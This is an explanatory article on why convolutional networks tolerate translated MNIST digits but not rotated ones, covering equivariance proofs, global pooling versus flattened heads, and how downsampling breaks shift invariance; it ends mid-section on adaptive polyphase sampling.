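# Translation invariance and rotation sensitivity in convolutional networks, and what they mean for robustness tests on MNIST

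## MNIST, convolutional networks, and the meaning of invariance

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. A convolutional neural network is an image classifier that applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Researchers often use the two together to study robustness, which is how well a classifier works when its inputs change. Two such studies got opposite results for one of the simplest changes, moving the digit within the image. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, found that it left their network's accuracy unchanged, while Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that it was the most harmful change they tried.

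Here, translation means moving the digit within the image without turning or resizing it, and rotation means turning the digit about the image centre by a stated angle.

### The making of MNIST

*The MNIST Database*, the page where LeCun, Cortes and Burges distribute the dataset, lists 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28×28 pixels, with values from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink, and is labeled as one of the ten digits from 0 to 9.

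The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as pure black-and-white scans, 128 pixels on a side. The makers of MNIST first scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box, keeping its proportions, which produced grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. They then shifted the digit to put its centre of mass (the average position of its ink) at the centre of a 28×28 field. A 20-pixel box in a 28-pixel field leaves about four blank pixels on each side, so a full-sized digit can move only about four pixels before part of it falls off the edge.

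Centring removes almost all variation in the digit's position, although individual strokes still fall in different places from one writer to the next. A classifier that learns from these images is therefore never trained on a 3 in the corner, for example.

Classifiers can become surprisingly dependent on this regularity. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the original processing steps, which nobody had fully recorded, and found a rounding error in the centring. The average digit's centre of mass lies half a pixel from the true centre of the image, an offset a person would hardly notice. Training on correctly centred images instead made performance on the standard test set substantially worse. LeCun and colleagues mention that methods that compare images with stored templates, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, make fewer errors when digits are centred by their bounding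 box rather than their centre of mass.

The standard version of MNIST keeps the natural slant of people's handwriting, which affects error rates. Some experimenters "deskewed" the images first, sliding the rows of pixels sideways until each digit's main axis was upright. In the results LeCun and colleagues list, this cut the error of a simple linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%, and that of a small network without convolutions from 4.7% to 1.6%.

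In *Morpho-MNIST*, a toolkit for measuring the shapes of MNIST digits, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) define slant as a horizontal shear, which moves each row sideways in proportion to its height. They compute it from how far the ink drifts sideways per row, and note that the formula for a rotation angle is different. Shearing a 7 tilts the stem and leaves the top bar level, whereas rotation tilts both. For a 1, which is nearly all stem, the two look much alike. The training images therefore contain something close to small rotations for some digits, but almost no translations for any of them. Based on the training data alone, one might expect a classifier to handle a slight rotation better than a translation.

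MNIST is an old and easy benchmark. Castro and colleagues attribute its continued use to its small images, the little computing power that experiments need, and the long record of earlier results to compare with. Being easy makes it useful for robustness tests. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, already got the error below 1% on the ordinary test images, so if such a network fails on a fifth of the same images after they are transformed, nearly all of those failures come from the transformation.

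### The parts of a convolutional network

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), the paper usually cited for MNIST, described convolutional networks as specifically designed to handle the variability of two-dimensional shapes. An image passes through the five parts of the design in roughly the following order.

A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. With x for the image, w for the weights and b for the bias, the response at row i and column j is

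y(i, j) = b + Σ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n),

where the sum runs over the nine positions (m, n) in the filter. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, for instance, responds strongly wherever bright ink gives way to dark background from left to right.

A filter's feature map is the grid of its responses across the image. A layer usually has dozens of filters, each producing its own map, and the filters of the next layer take all of these maps as input. Each filter uses the same nine weights at every position. In a fully connected layer, by contrast, each unit would have a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and what it learned about a stroke in one place would not apply to the same stroke elsewhere.

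Each convolution is followed by a nonlinearity, a fixed function that acts on every response separately. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, no matter how many layers it had.

Pooling then shrinks the feature maps. The network divides each map into small blocks, typically 2×2, and keeps only the maximum or average of each block, so a 28×28 map becomes 14×14. Most networks alternate convolution and pooling several times, so each unit in later layers draws on a larger region of the original image.

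The classifier head, the last part of the network, turns the final feature maps into ten scores, one per digit. It has two main designs. A flattened head lists every value from every map and gives each its own weight. With 64 final maps of 7×7, that makes 3,136 inputs, and a response in the top left corner has a different weight from the same response in the middle. Global pooling first reduces each map to its average or maximum, so the head receives only 64 inputs and no direct record of where in the map the responses occurred.

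Training sets the weights of the filters and the head together, adjusting them little by little to reduce the errors on the labelled images.

### Equivariance and invariance

Two words describe what happens to a function's output when someone transforms its input. Let f be the function, x the input and T the transformation. The function is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a corresponding transformation of the output. A photocopier is an everyday example. Slide the page two centimetres along the glass and the picture on the copy slides too. If the copier is set to half size, the picture slides by only one centimetre, which is why the definition has T′ and not simply T again.

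The function is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the output does not change at all. A kitchen scale shows the same weight wherever on the pan the apple sits. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which T′ does nothing.

A convolutional layer is equivariant to translation, meaning that translating its input translates its output (Wagstaff and Fuchs, *CNNs and Equivariance*). A digit classifier as a whole should be invariant to translation, since a 3 is a 3 wherever it appears in the image. Equivariant layers alone don't make a classifier invariant, which also depends on the pooling and the head. Invariance is not always desirable. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a classifier with full rotation invariance could not tell the two apart.

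The equation for invariance is also stricter than what most experiments measure. It requires the same output for each image, whereas experimenters usually report accuracy over a whole test set. Accuracy can stay the same while the classifier's scores change, or even while it gets some images newly wrong and an equal number newly right. "Accuracy did not change under translation" is therefore a weaker claim than "the network is invariant to translation", though people often treat the two as the same.

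A network can get invariance from its architecture or learn it from data. Invariance built into the architecture holds whatever values the weights take, at least so far as the mathematical idealisation holds. If the training set shows 3s in many positions, all labelled 3, training will push the network towards giving them the same answer. Data augmentation deliberately provides such examples by adding transformed copies of the training images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges list LeNet-5 at 0.95% error with ordinary training and at 0.8% with extra training images that were randomly shifted, scaled, skewed and compressed.

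The Technical University of Denmark's lecture slides on geometric deep learning (DTU, 2021) list three drawbacks of learning invariance through data augmentation. Augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance, it uses up part of the network's capacity, and it leads to redundant features, since the network may have to learn separate detectors for several versions of one pattern. The slides argue for building more symmetry into the architecture, so they probably stress the drawbacks of augmentation, but the lack of a guarantee is hard to dispute. A network trained on shifts of up to two pixels may not tolerate a shift of ten.

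MNIST images are centred, so a network trained only on plain MNIST can learn almost no translation invariance from the data. Any tolerance of large translations has to come mainly from its architecture. Some tolerance of small tilts may come from the slant of the digits in the training data.

### Distribution shift, risk and harm

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. MNIST was built to remove one from NIST's earlier data. NIST had intended digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students for testing, but the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise. A poor test result could therefore have reflected the change of writers as much as any fault in the classifier, so MNIST mixes digits from both groups in each set. Robustness tests deliberately reintroduce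 a distribution shift by translating or rotating only the test digits.

Whether a shift matters depends on the model's risk, which is its expected loss on a distribution. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. A test set only estimates this rate, and for an error rate near 1% on 10,000 images, Yadav and Bottou give a 95% margin of about ±0.2 percentage points.

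Podkopaev and Ramdas use risk to separate shifts that call for action from shifts that one can ignore. The user first picks a tolerance, ε. A shift is harmful if

risk on the new data > risk on the original data + ε,

and benign otherwise, which includes the cases where the risk falls. Suppose a network makes 1% errors on ordinary digits and the user will accept ten percentage points more. A shift that raises the error rate to 8% is benign, and one that raises it to 15% is harmful.

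Whether a shift is benign or harmful depends on the model and the tolerance for added error, not on how much the data change. In one illustration by Podkopaev and Ramdas, two classes of points lie far apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The data look very different afterwards, but a model that separates the classes well still does so, and the shift is benign. If the classes overlap, a similar change in their shares can raise the error rate noticeably. Likewise, a translation of digits may be benign for one network and harmful for another, and a stricter tolerance can make a benign shift harmful even if the network and images stay the same. A claim that translation is benign is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the tolerance.

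### Two meanings of zero-padding

One more term needs care, because researchers use "zero-padding" for two different operations and both affect how a network responds to translation.

Layer padding takes place inside the network. A 3×3 filter fits into a 28×28 image in only 26×26 positions, so a convolution without padding trims one pixel from every side of the feature map. To keep the output the same size as the input, many convolutional layers each add a border of zeros around their input, one pixel wide for a 3×3 filter.

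In canvas padding, the experimenter adds blank pixels around each training and test image once, before it enters the network, to give the digit room to move. Kozyra and Reinert enlarged their MNIST images from 28×28 to 64×64 this way so that translation would not push parts of a digit out of view. If the added pixels are spread evenly, the free space on each side of a digit grows from about four pixels to about 22. A network can use layer padding with or without canvas padding, but the phrase "zero-padded the images", without further detail, usually refers to canvas padding.

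## How convolution and pooling produce translation invariance

To give the same answer wherever a digit sits, a network needs convolutional layers whose feature maps shift with the digit, and a head whose output does not depend on where in those maps the responses fall. Convolution meets the first requirement under a few assumptions, and global pooling meets the second. A flattened head's output does depend on position, so a network that has one may fail on a shifted digit that it recognises in the centre.

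Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the idea that convolution produces translation invariance to Fukushima's neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks from the 1980s. Fukushima argued that because every layer was convolutional, moving the input pattern would leave the final response unchanged.

### Why convolutional layers are equivariant to translation

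The proof is easiest in one dimension, where the input is a row of numbers x(u), one for each whole number u, and the filter is a short list of weights w(v). The layer computes the feature map

(x⋆w)(u) = Σ_v x(u + v) w(v).

This is the formula from the previous section, but it uses one coordinate instead of two and leaves out the bias for now. In two dimensions, u and v become pairs of coordinates and the argument stays the same.

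Write T_t x for the signal moved t places to the right. Its value at position u is whatever used to sit t places further left, so (T_t x)(u) = x(u − t). Now apply the filter to the moved signal:

((T_t x)⋆w)(u) = Σ_v (T_t x)(u + v) w(v), by the definition of the layer,

= Σ_v x(u + v − t) w(v), by the definition of the shift,

= Σ_v x((u − t) + v) w(v), by regrouping,

= (x⋆w)(u − t), which is the layer's formula at position u − t,

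= (T_t(x⋆w))(u), by the definition of the shift again.

Shifting and then filtering therefore gives the same result as filtering and then shifting. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives the same derivation for images with many feature maps and shows that it fails for rotation.

The proof depends on the shared weights. The fourth line requires the filter at position u − t to be the same as the filter at position u. If every position had its own filter, the sum would still contain the weights for u, and it would no longer equal the original response at u − t.

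Adding a bias preserves equivariance as long as each feature map uses the same bias at every position. A nonlinearity φ that acts on each response separately, such as ReLU, also preserves it. Shifting a map y by t and then applying φ gives φ(y(u − t)) at position u, and applying φ before the shift gives the same result. A layer with many input maps adds up several such responses, all shifted by the same amount, so their sum shifts by that amount too. Since each layer's output shifts with its input, a stack of any depth is also equivariant.

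The derivation makes three assumptions:

- There are no borders. The sum uses x(u + v) at every position, as if the signal went on for ever.
- There is no downsampling, so the layer keeps the response at every position.
- The shift is a whole number of pixels. Moving an image by half a pixel means computing new values between the old ones, which is more than relabelling positions.

Real networks usually violate at least one of the first two conditions. *Equivariance and generalization in neural networks* (2021), a paper on grid-based models in physics, describes a setting where the symmetry is exact. Every layer moves its filter one position at a time, and the image wraps around, so whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left.

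### What weight sharing saves

A locally connected network has small filters like a convolutional one, but a separate set of weights at each position. It can still become translation invariant if training makes all its filters equal. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, worked out how much longer that takes. A network of each kind learned to imitate a third, convolutional network from random inputs with P positions, and both summed the responses from all positions to produce their output. When the positions were uncorrelated, both networks' learning followed exactly the same course, but the locally connected one needed P times as many training steps and, because each step used a new example, P times as much data.

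A convolutional network's advantage over a locally connected one shrinks when the positions are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of positions, the locally connected network learned faster than the factor of P predicts. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit are strongly correlated, so a convolutional network on MNIST probably gains less than the full factor. With noisy labels and the same learning rate for both networks, the locally connected network ended with the lower error. When Mori and Weber tuned the rate for each network, the convolutional one had the lower error after long training.

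### From equivariance to invariance

Equivariance leaves the classifier with a feature map that has moved. Global average pooling replaces a map y of N positions by the single number

(1/N) Σ_u y(u).

After a shift, the sum runs over y(u − t) instead. These are the same N values in a different order, so the average and maximum are unchanged. Azulay and Weiss point out that if a network never downsamples and ends in global pooling, it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, whether or not the training set contained anything similar. This holds for any weights, even before training. Any layers after the pooling receive the same numbers and produce the same scores.

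A flattened head computes a score for each digit class as

s = Σ_u a(u) y(u),

with a separate weight a(u) for every position. (With several feature maps, the score adds up one such sum per map, plus a bias.) After a shift of t the score becomes

Σ_u a(u) y(u − t) = Σ_u a(u + t) y(u).

Moving the digit to the right has the same effect as leaving it in place and moving all the head's weights to the left. The score stays the same for every possible map only if a(u + t) = a(u) at every position. For this to hold for all shifts, the weights must all be equal, which makes the head a global average multiplied by a constant. Global pooling is therefore a flattened head whose positions share one weight, much as convolution is a locally connected layer whose positions share one set of weights.

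*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains that a translation rearranges the entries of the flattened list but not the weights, so each response is multiplied by a weight meant for a different position. *Equivariance and generalization in neural networks* notes that flattening also ties the network to one image size, because a larger image would produce a longer list. With global pooling, the same head works on a 28×28 image and a 64×64 one.

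### A worked example

Take the seven-value signal 0 0 1 3 0 0 0, which has one bump, and the two-entry filter (−1, 1). The filter subtracts each value from the one to its right, so its output is positive where the signal rises. It fits in six positions and gives 0 1 2 −3 0 0. ReLU turns the −3 into 0. Suppose the flattened head has the weights 0, 1, 2, −3, 0, 0, and a positive score means "class A".

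| Shift | Signal | Feature map after ReLU | Global average | Flattened head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 3 0 0 0 | 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 3 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 3 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 0 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The feature map moves one place for each place the bump moves, as the proof shows, and the global average stays at 0.5 throughout. The flattened head's output changes from a clear yes to a clear no after one step, because the response of 2 is now multiplied by the weight of −3. After three steps, both responses are multiplied by weights of zero, so the score is the same as for a blank signal.

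Without ReLU, the first feature map would be 0 1 2 −3 0 0, and its average would be zero. The same would be true of every signal with blank ends, because averaging a filtered signal gives the same result as averaging the signal itself and multiplying by the sum of the filter's weights, here −1 + 1 = 0. The arrangement of the weights would have no effect on the average. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) proves a general version of this result and concludes that a network needs a nonlinearity between its last convolution and the global average, because otherwise the last convolutional layer adds no effective depth.

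### What a flattened head learns from centred digits

The weights in the example are made up, but training on centred digits tends to produce both misleading weights near the middle and uninformative ones further out.

During training, each weight a(u) changes in proportion to the response it multiplies. For a loss L, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a(u) = (∂L/∂s) · y(u).

If y(u) is zero for every training image, this gradient is always zero and the labels have no influence on the weight. This applies to a large part of a padded canvas. When centred 28×28 images sit in the middle of a 64×64 canvas, about four-fifths of the pixels are blank in every training image. (Blank regions can also produce a constant non-zero response because of the biases. Training does then change the weights there, but since the response is the same for all images, the weights can only act as an extra bias and learn nothing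 about telling digits apart.)

The values such weights end up with depend on how the network is trained. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a closely related case, the first-layer weights attached to MNIST's corner pixels, which are always blank. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives these weights towards zero. A Bayesian network, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights, leaves them at random values, so any ink in a corner at test time adds noise to the predictions. The same reasoning applies to a flattened head. With a penalty, a digit far from the centre contributes almost nothing to the scores, so the network gives nearly the same answer for every such digit and gets about 10% right. Without a penalty, the weights keep their random starting values, and the digit's features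 add arbitrary amounts to all ten scores.

The weights closer to the centre were learned from centred digits and may be wrong for a digit that has moved. When all digits are centred, a vertical stroke left of centre is good evidence for a 6 or a 0. If a 1 moves a few pixels to the left, its stem lands in the same place and adds to the head's score for a 6.

### Experiments with the two kinds of head

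In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) tested this with VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it to sort 24 unfamiliar objects into two categories, showing every object at a single location, and then moved the objects by up to four times their own width. With global average pooling, accuracy stayed perfect at every location. Without it, a network trained from scratch did not generalise much beyond the trained location. They also list earlier experiments on MNIST digits shown in one place, in which the accuracy of two networks without global pooling fell to chance (10%) after shifts of 10 and 30 pixels.

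The one exception was a network without global pooling that had first learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It still got about 85% right at the furthest locations. ImageNet shows objects in many positions, so the network had apparently learned a tolerance of translation that carried over to the new objects. A network with a flattened head can therefore tolerate translation, but it has to learn to do so from data.

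In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) came closest to the conditions of the proof by testing a baseline network with no downsampling. They padded MNIST images to 40×40 and compared the network's output before and after random shifts of up to 10 pixels, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The network was 99.36% accurate on unshifted digits, but the average similarity was only 0.248. Its convolutional layers were equivariant apart from edge effects, but this did little to make the output invariant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same design had an average similarity of 0.630. When Mouton and colleagues added global average pooling to it, shifts within the canvas changed none of its predictions.

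A flattened head can remove all the benefit of equivariance. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) shifted CIFAR-10 images and found that a wide convolutional network with a flattened head lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network, which is not equivariant. A narrower convolutional network with a penalty on large weights was more robust, and one with global average pooling was the most robust. Theory predicts the result for wide networks. According to *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018), a Bayesian convolutional network without pooling makes the same predictions as a locally connected one in the limit of infinitely many feature maps, so weight sharing makes no difference.

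The location of the digit can also survive deep into a network. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) trained networks on transformed MNIST digits and generated images consistent with the information remaining in a late layer. When the network had no global pooling, the generated digits appeared in the original location, so the final layer had to discard that information. Global pooling removed the location before that point. The estimated difference between the two networks was about 4.5 nats of information, enough to pick out one of roughly 90 equally likely alternatives.

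Global pooling doesn't always produce translation invariance. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained several networks from scratch on images at one location and tested them across the whole canvas. VGG-16 with global average pooling was about 98% invariant. The newer ResNet-50, which has global average pooling as standard, was not. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that downsampling inside the network was the cause.

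### What global pooling costs

*Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling as a replacement for fully connected layers, which were prone to overfitting. The network had one final feature map per class and used the average of each map as the score for that class. Averaging has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit, and tolerance of translation was an added benefit.

However, position can be useful. Cohen and Welling warn that invariant features make it impossible to check whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement. For example, a curve and a stem can form a 6 or a 9, depending on their arrangement. The convolutional layers can avoid this problem by recognising the arrangement before pooling, but this requires a receptive field (the region of the image that can influence one unit) large enough to cover most of the digit, which a shallow network with small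 filters may not have.

A flattened head loses nothing by relying on absolute position when digits are centred. Kayhan and van Gemert mention in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that early versions of LeNet with fully connected layers outperformed a purely convolutional design. Someone choosing an architecture for accuracy on ordinary MNIST therefore has little reason to prefer global pooling, and may end up with a network that is fragile under translation.

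### Adding global pooling to VGG-16

A study from April 2026 measured this trade-off using the original VGG-16, called Base, and three modified versions. Flat keeps a flattened head, Final applies global average pooling after the last convolutional stage, and Multi applies it at several depths.

The researchers shifted ImageNet test images over a grid of horizontal and vertical displacements and recorded the accuracy at each. They measured translation sensitivity as the accuracy on centred images minus the accuracy on displaced ones, averaged over the grid. The last column below is the sum of this drop and the mean accuracy, and does not appear in the study.

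| Variant | Mean accuracy over all displacements | Average drop | Implied accuracy when centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64% | 9 points | 73% |
| Flat | 67% | 9 points | 76% |
| Final | 66.4% | 6 points | 72% |
| Multi | 63.6% | 5 points | 69% |

Final and Multi were steadier than the two variants without global pooling, but they started from a lower accuracy. Multi had the smallest drop but was no more accurate than Base on average. Final looks like the better compromise because it was only about one point less accurate than Base on centred images and more than two points more accurate on average. The study's summary pairs Final's accuracy of 66.4% with Multi's drop of 5 points.

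Global pooling also reduced the number of trainable parameters from 5.2 million to 82,000, and the total from 138 million to 14 million. Most of the saving comes from the connections between the last feature maps of VGG-16 and the original head. These maps contain 7×7×512 = 25,088 values, and connecting each of them to 4,096 units takes about 103 million weights. Global pooling reduces the 25,088 values to 512.

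The differences were much larger on MNIST. At the worst displacements, Base lost up to all of its accuracy, while Multi lost at most about 4 points on 128×128 images. The contrast with ImageNet is again probably because photographs show objects in many positions, especially when randomly cropped in training, whereas MNIST digits are centred.

The benefit was specific to translation. When the researchers rotated ImageNet images by up to 20 degrees, every variant lost accuracy, with Base and Flat losing the least. Some sensitivity to translation also remained. In a small test network with global average pooling, accuracy on MNIST rose and fell regularly as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the size of the network's pooling blocks.

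## How downsampling and image borders break translation invariance

The proof that convolutional layers are equivariant assumes that each layer keeps all its responses and that the image has no borders. Most networks downsample, discarding some responses to save computation, and real images have borders. Even a network that ends in global pooling can therefore change its prediction when a digit moves, sometimes by only one pixel.

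### How downsampling changes the total response

The table shows the results of max pooling and average pooling in pairs for the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 and for the same signal moved one and two places to the right.

| Shift | Signal | Max pooling | Sum | Average pooling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 | 2 | 0 0.5 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 |

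In the original signal, both ones fall into the same pair. After a shift of one, they fall into different pairs and max pooling outputs a one for each, so the sum of the outputs doubles. Global average pooling at the end of the network would pass this difference on to the classifier.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling into two steps to show which one breaks translation invariance. The first step takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 into 0 1 1 1 0. This step is equivariant. The second step keeps only every other value, here the first, third and fifth. These positions are fixed, so when the signal moves, the step keeps different parts of it.

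Average pooling gives a sum of 1 every time because each value belongs to exactly one pair and contributes half its size. A later nonlinearity can still break this equality. Suppose the next layer adds a bias of −0.5 and then applies ReLU. The pooled signal 0 1 0 becomes 0 0.5 0, with a sum of 0.5, but 0 0.5 0.5 becomes 0 0 0. Both pooled signals had the same total, but the first had a single value of 1, which stayed above zero, while the second had two values of 0.5, which the bias reduced to zero.

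A shift of two places, by contrast, moves whole pairs, so the pooled signal keeps its values and moves by one place. In general, shifting the input by a multiple of the total stride shifts the final feature map without changing its values, apart from border effects. The total stride is the product of all the layers' strides, so three layers that each halve the feature map have a total stride of 8. In two dimensions, both the horizontal and the vertical shift must be multiples of 8, which is true of only one translation in 64. For InceptionResNetV2, a large network for classifying photographs, Azulay and Weiss put the total stride at 60 and the share of translations that meet this condition at one in 3,600.

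Zhang observed this pattern layer by layer in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The feature maps were perfectly equivariant up to the first downsampling step. After it, they were exactly equivariant only for shifts in multiples of two pixels, and this interval doubled with each further downsampling step. The same mechanism explains why accuracy in the April 2026 study of global pooling peaked at regular intervals as the digit moved.

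### The sampling theorem

Azulay and Weiss explain the failure with the sampling theorem from signal processing. According to the theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, where frequency means how rapidly the signal's values rise and fall. With fewer samples, rapid changes look like slower ones, which is called aliasing. For example, a wheel on film seems to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second.

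A feature map has a response r(x) at every position x, and downsampling keeps only the responses at the grid positions x_i. Azulay and Weiss call the map shiftable if the kept responses are enough to reconstruct all the others:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K Σ_i r(x_i),

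where K is the same constant for every grid position. The left side is the sum over the full feature map, which does not change when the image moves. The sum over the kept responses must therefore stay the same too, and global pooling gives an invariant result despite the downsampling.

This depends on smooth feature maps. A filter that responds only when a corner of a stroke lies exactly at its centre produces a feature map with a single spike. Downsampling with a stride of 2 keeps the spike if the corner is on an even pixel and discards it if the corner is on an odd one. A filter that responds more broadly would leave a nonzero value on the sampled grid in either case.

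Convolution cannot restore frequencies that an earlier blur has removed, so a purely linear network could blur the image once and downsample without aliasing from then on. ReLU, however, adds high frequencies because it cuts a smooth curve off sharply at zero. Each nonlinearity can therefore reintroduce frequencies too high for the downsampled grid to represent.

### One-pixel shifts of photographs

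To find out how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss took six trained ImageNet networks and 1,000 random test images. They changed each image by one pixel and recorded how often the network's top answer changed. They did this in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black 224×224 background, and moved it by one pixel.
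- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the nearby photograph.
- They placed the small photograph on black and enlarged it by one pixel without moving it.

For some networks and procedures, the chance that a small change to the image would change the network's answer was as high as 30%. For VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the rates were about 5 to 14% with cropped images and 11 to 29% with small images on a black background. People could not see the difference between the two versions of an image. The experimenters applied a fixed small change to every image, rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, as they would in an adversarial attack.

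The difference between the procedures probably comes from training, which apparently made the networks tolerant of shifts only for images like those in the training set. The training images were randomly cropped photographs, and few or none were small and surrounded by black. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded image, shifting it changed the prediction about 10% of the time near the normal size and about 30% of the time near 100 pixels. Even among ordinary crops, failure rates were near zero for images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for the least typical ones.

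Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the feature maps at different depths of each network. Classifiers that used early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift. This rate rose with depth, as expected if every downsampling step and nonlinearity further reduces invariance. A small CIFAR-10 network without downsampling was completely translation invariant and about as accurate as a version with downsampling, at roughly 80%. For large photographs, however, running a network without downsampling would take far too much computation.

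### Why more downsampling helped on MNIST

Mouton and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took the MNIST network without downsampling from the previous section and set the stride to 2 in one, two or all three of its 2×2 max-pooling layers. In the same shift test, average cosine similarity rose from 0.248 without downsampling to 0.383 with a total stride of 4 and 0.447 with a total stride of 8.

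They explain this by separating how far a shift moves the responses in the final feature maps from how much it changes their values. Downsampling reduces the movement. With a total stride of 8, for example, a shift of eight pixels moves the responses by one position. Downsampling also tends to change the values, for the reasons above.

How much a shift changes the downsampled values depends on how similar neighbouring values are. Take the signal 0 0 2 2 3 3 0 0 and keep every second value, starting with the second, which gives 0 2 3 0. After a shift of one place to the right, the same positions still hold 0 2 3 0. After a shift of two, they hold 0 0 2 3, the same pattern moved by one position. MNIST digits have fairly thick strokes on an even background, so they lose little from downsampling.

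Downsampling reduces how far the responses move but also changes their values, and which effect matters more depends on the type of head. Mouton and colleagues used a flattened head, which gives steadier scores when the responses move less. Global pooling is unaffected by movement, so in a network that uses it, downsampling has only the harmful effect of changing the values. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Several of Azulay and Weiss's networks end in global pooling. They also shifted images by only one pixel, which leaves little movement to reduce, and used photographs, which contain much finer detail than digits.

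Mouton and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 photographs support this account, because downsampling helped a flattened head only when the feature maps were smooth enough. With 2×2 max pooling, a total stride of 8 gave slightly lower similarity than no downsampling (0.610 against 0.630). With 5×5 pooling, which makes neighbouring values more alike, the same stride raised the similarity from 0.618 to 0.791.

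### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang's repair adds a blur between the two steps of max pooling. The network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then discards every other value. A simple blur replaces each value with a weighted average that gives weight ½ to the value itself and ¼ to each of its two neighbours.

In the example from the start of this section, the overlapping maxima are 0 1 1 1 0. Blurring them gives 0.25 0.75 1 0.75 0.25, and keeping every other value leaves 0.25 1 0.25. For the shifted signal, the same steps leave 0 0.75 0.75. Both results sum to 1.5, whereas without the blur the sums were 1 and 2. With these weights the sums always agree away from the borders, because each value adds half of itself to the total. A value at a kept position adds that half there, and a value between two kept positions adds a quarter to each.

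Researchers usually report the benefit as shift consistency, which is how often a network assigns the same class to two shifted versions of an image. It differs from accuracy because a network that assigns the same wrong class to both versions still counts as consistent. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, Zhang's widest blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.0%. On ImageNet the gains were smaller, and ResNet50's consistency rose by at most 2.1 percentage points.

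Blurring helps on MNIST too. When Mouton and colleagues added it to their network with a total stride of 4, the average similarity under shifts rose from 0.383 to 0.654. Accuracy on unshifted digits fell only slightly, from 99.38% to 99.35%.

Blurring only partly fixes the problem because nonlinearities still follow the blur. The two downsampled signals above have the same sum but different shapes, so a bias of −0.8 followed by ReLU would leave 0.2 of one and nothing of the other. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small photographs with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. A stronger blur would not solve this. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that even an ideal blur leaves some difference between the two sampled signals, which ReLU can then enlarge.

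### Choosing the grid from the image

Chaman and Dokmanić's own repair, adaptive polyphase sampling, changes which values the network keeps when it downsamples. Downsampling by 2 can keep the values at either the odd or the even positions, and ordinary networks always keep the same positions. When the signal moves by one place, the values at odd positions move to even ones. Both sets of values still exist, so the network only has to keep the same set as before the move.

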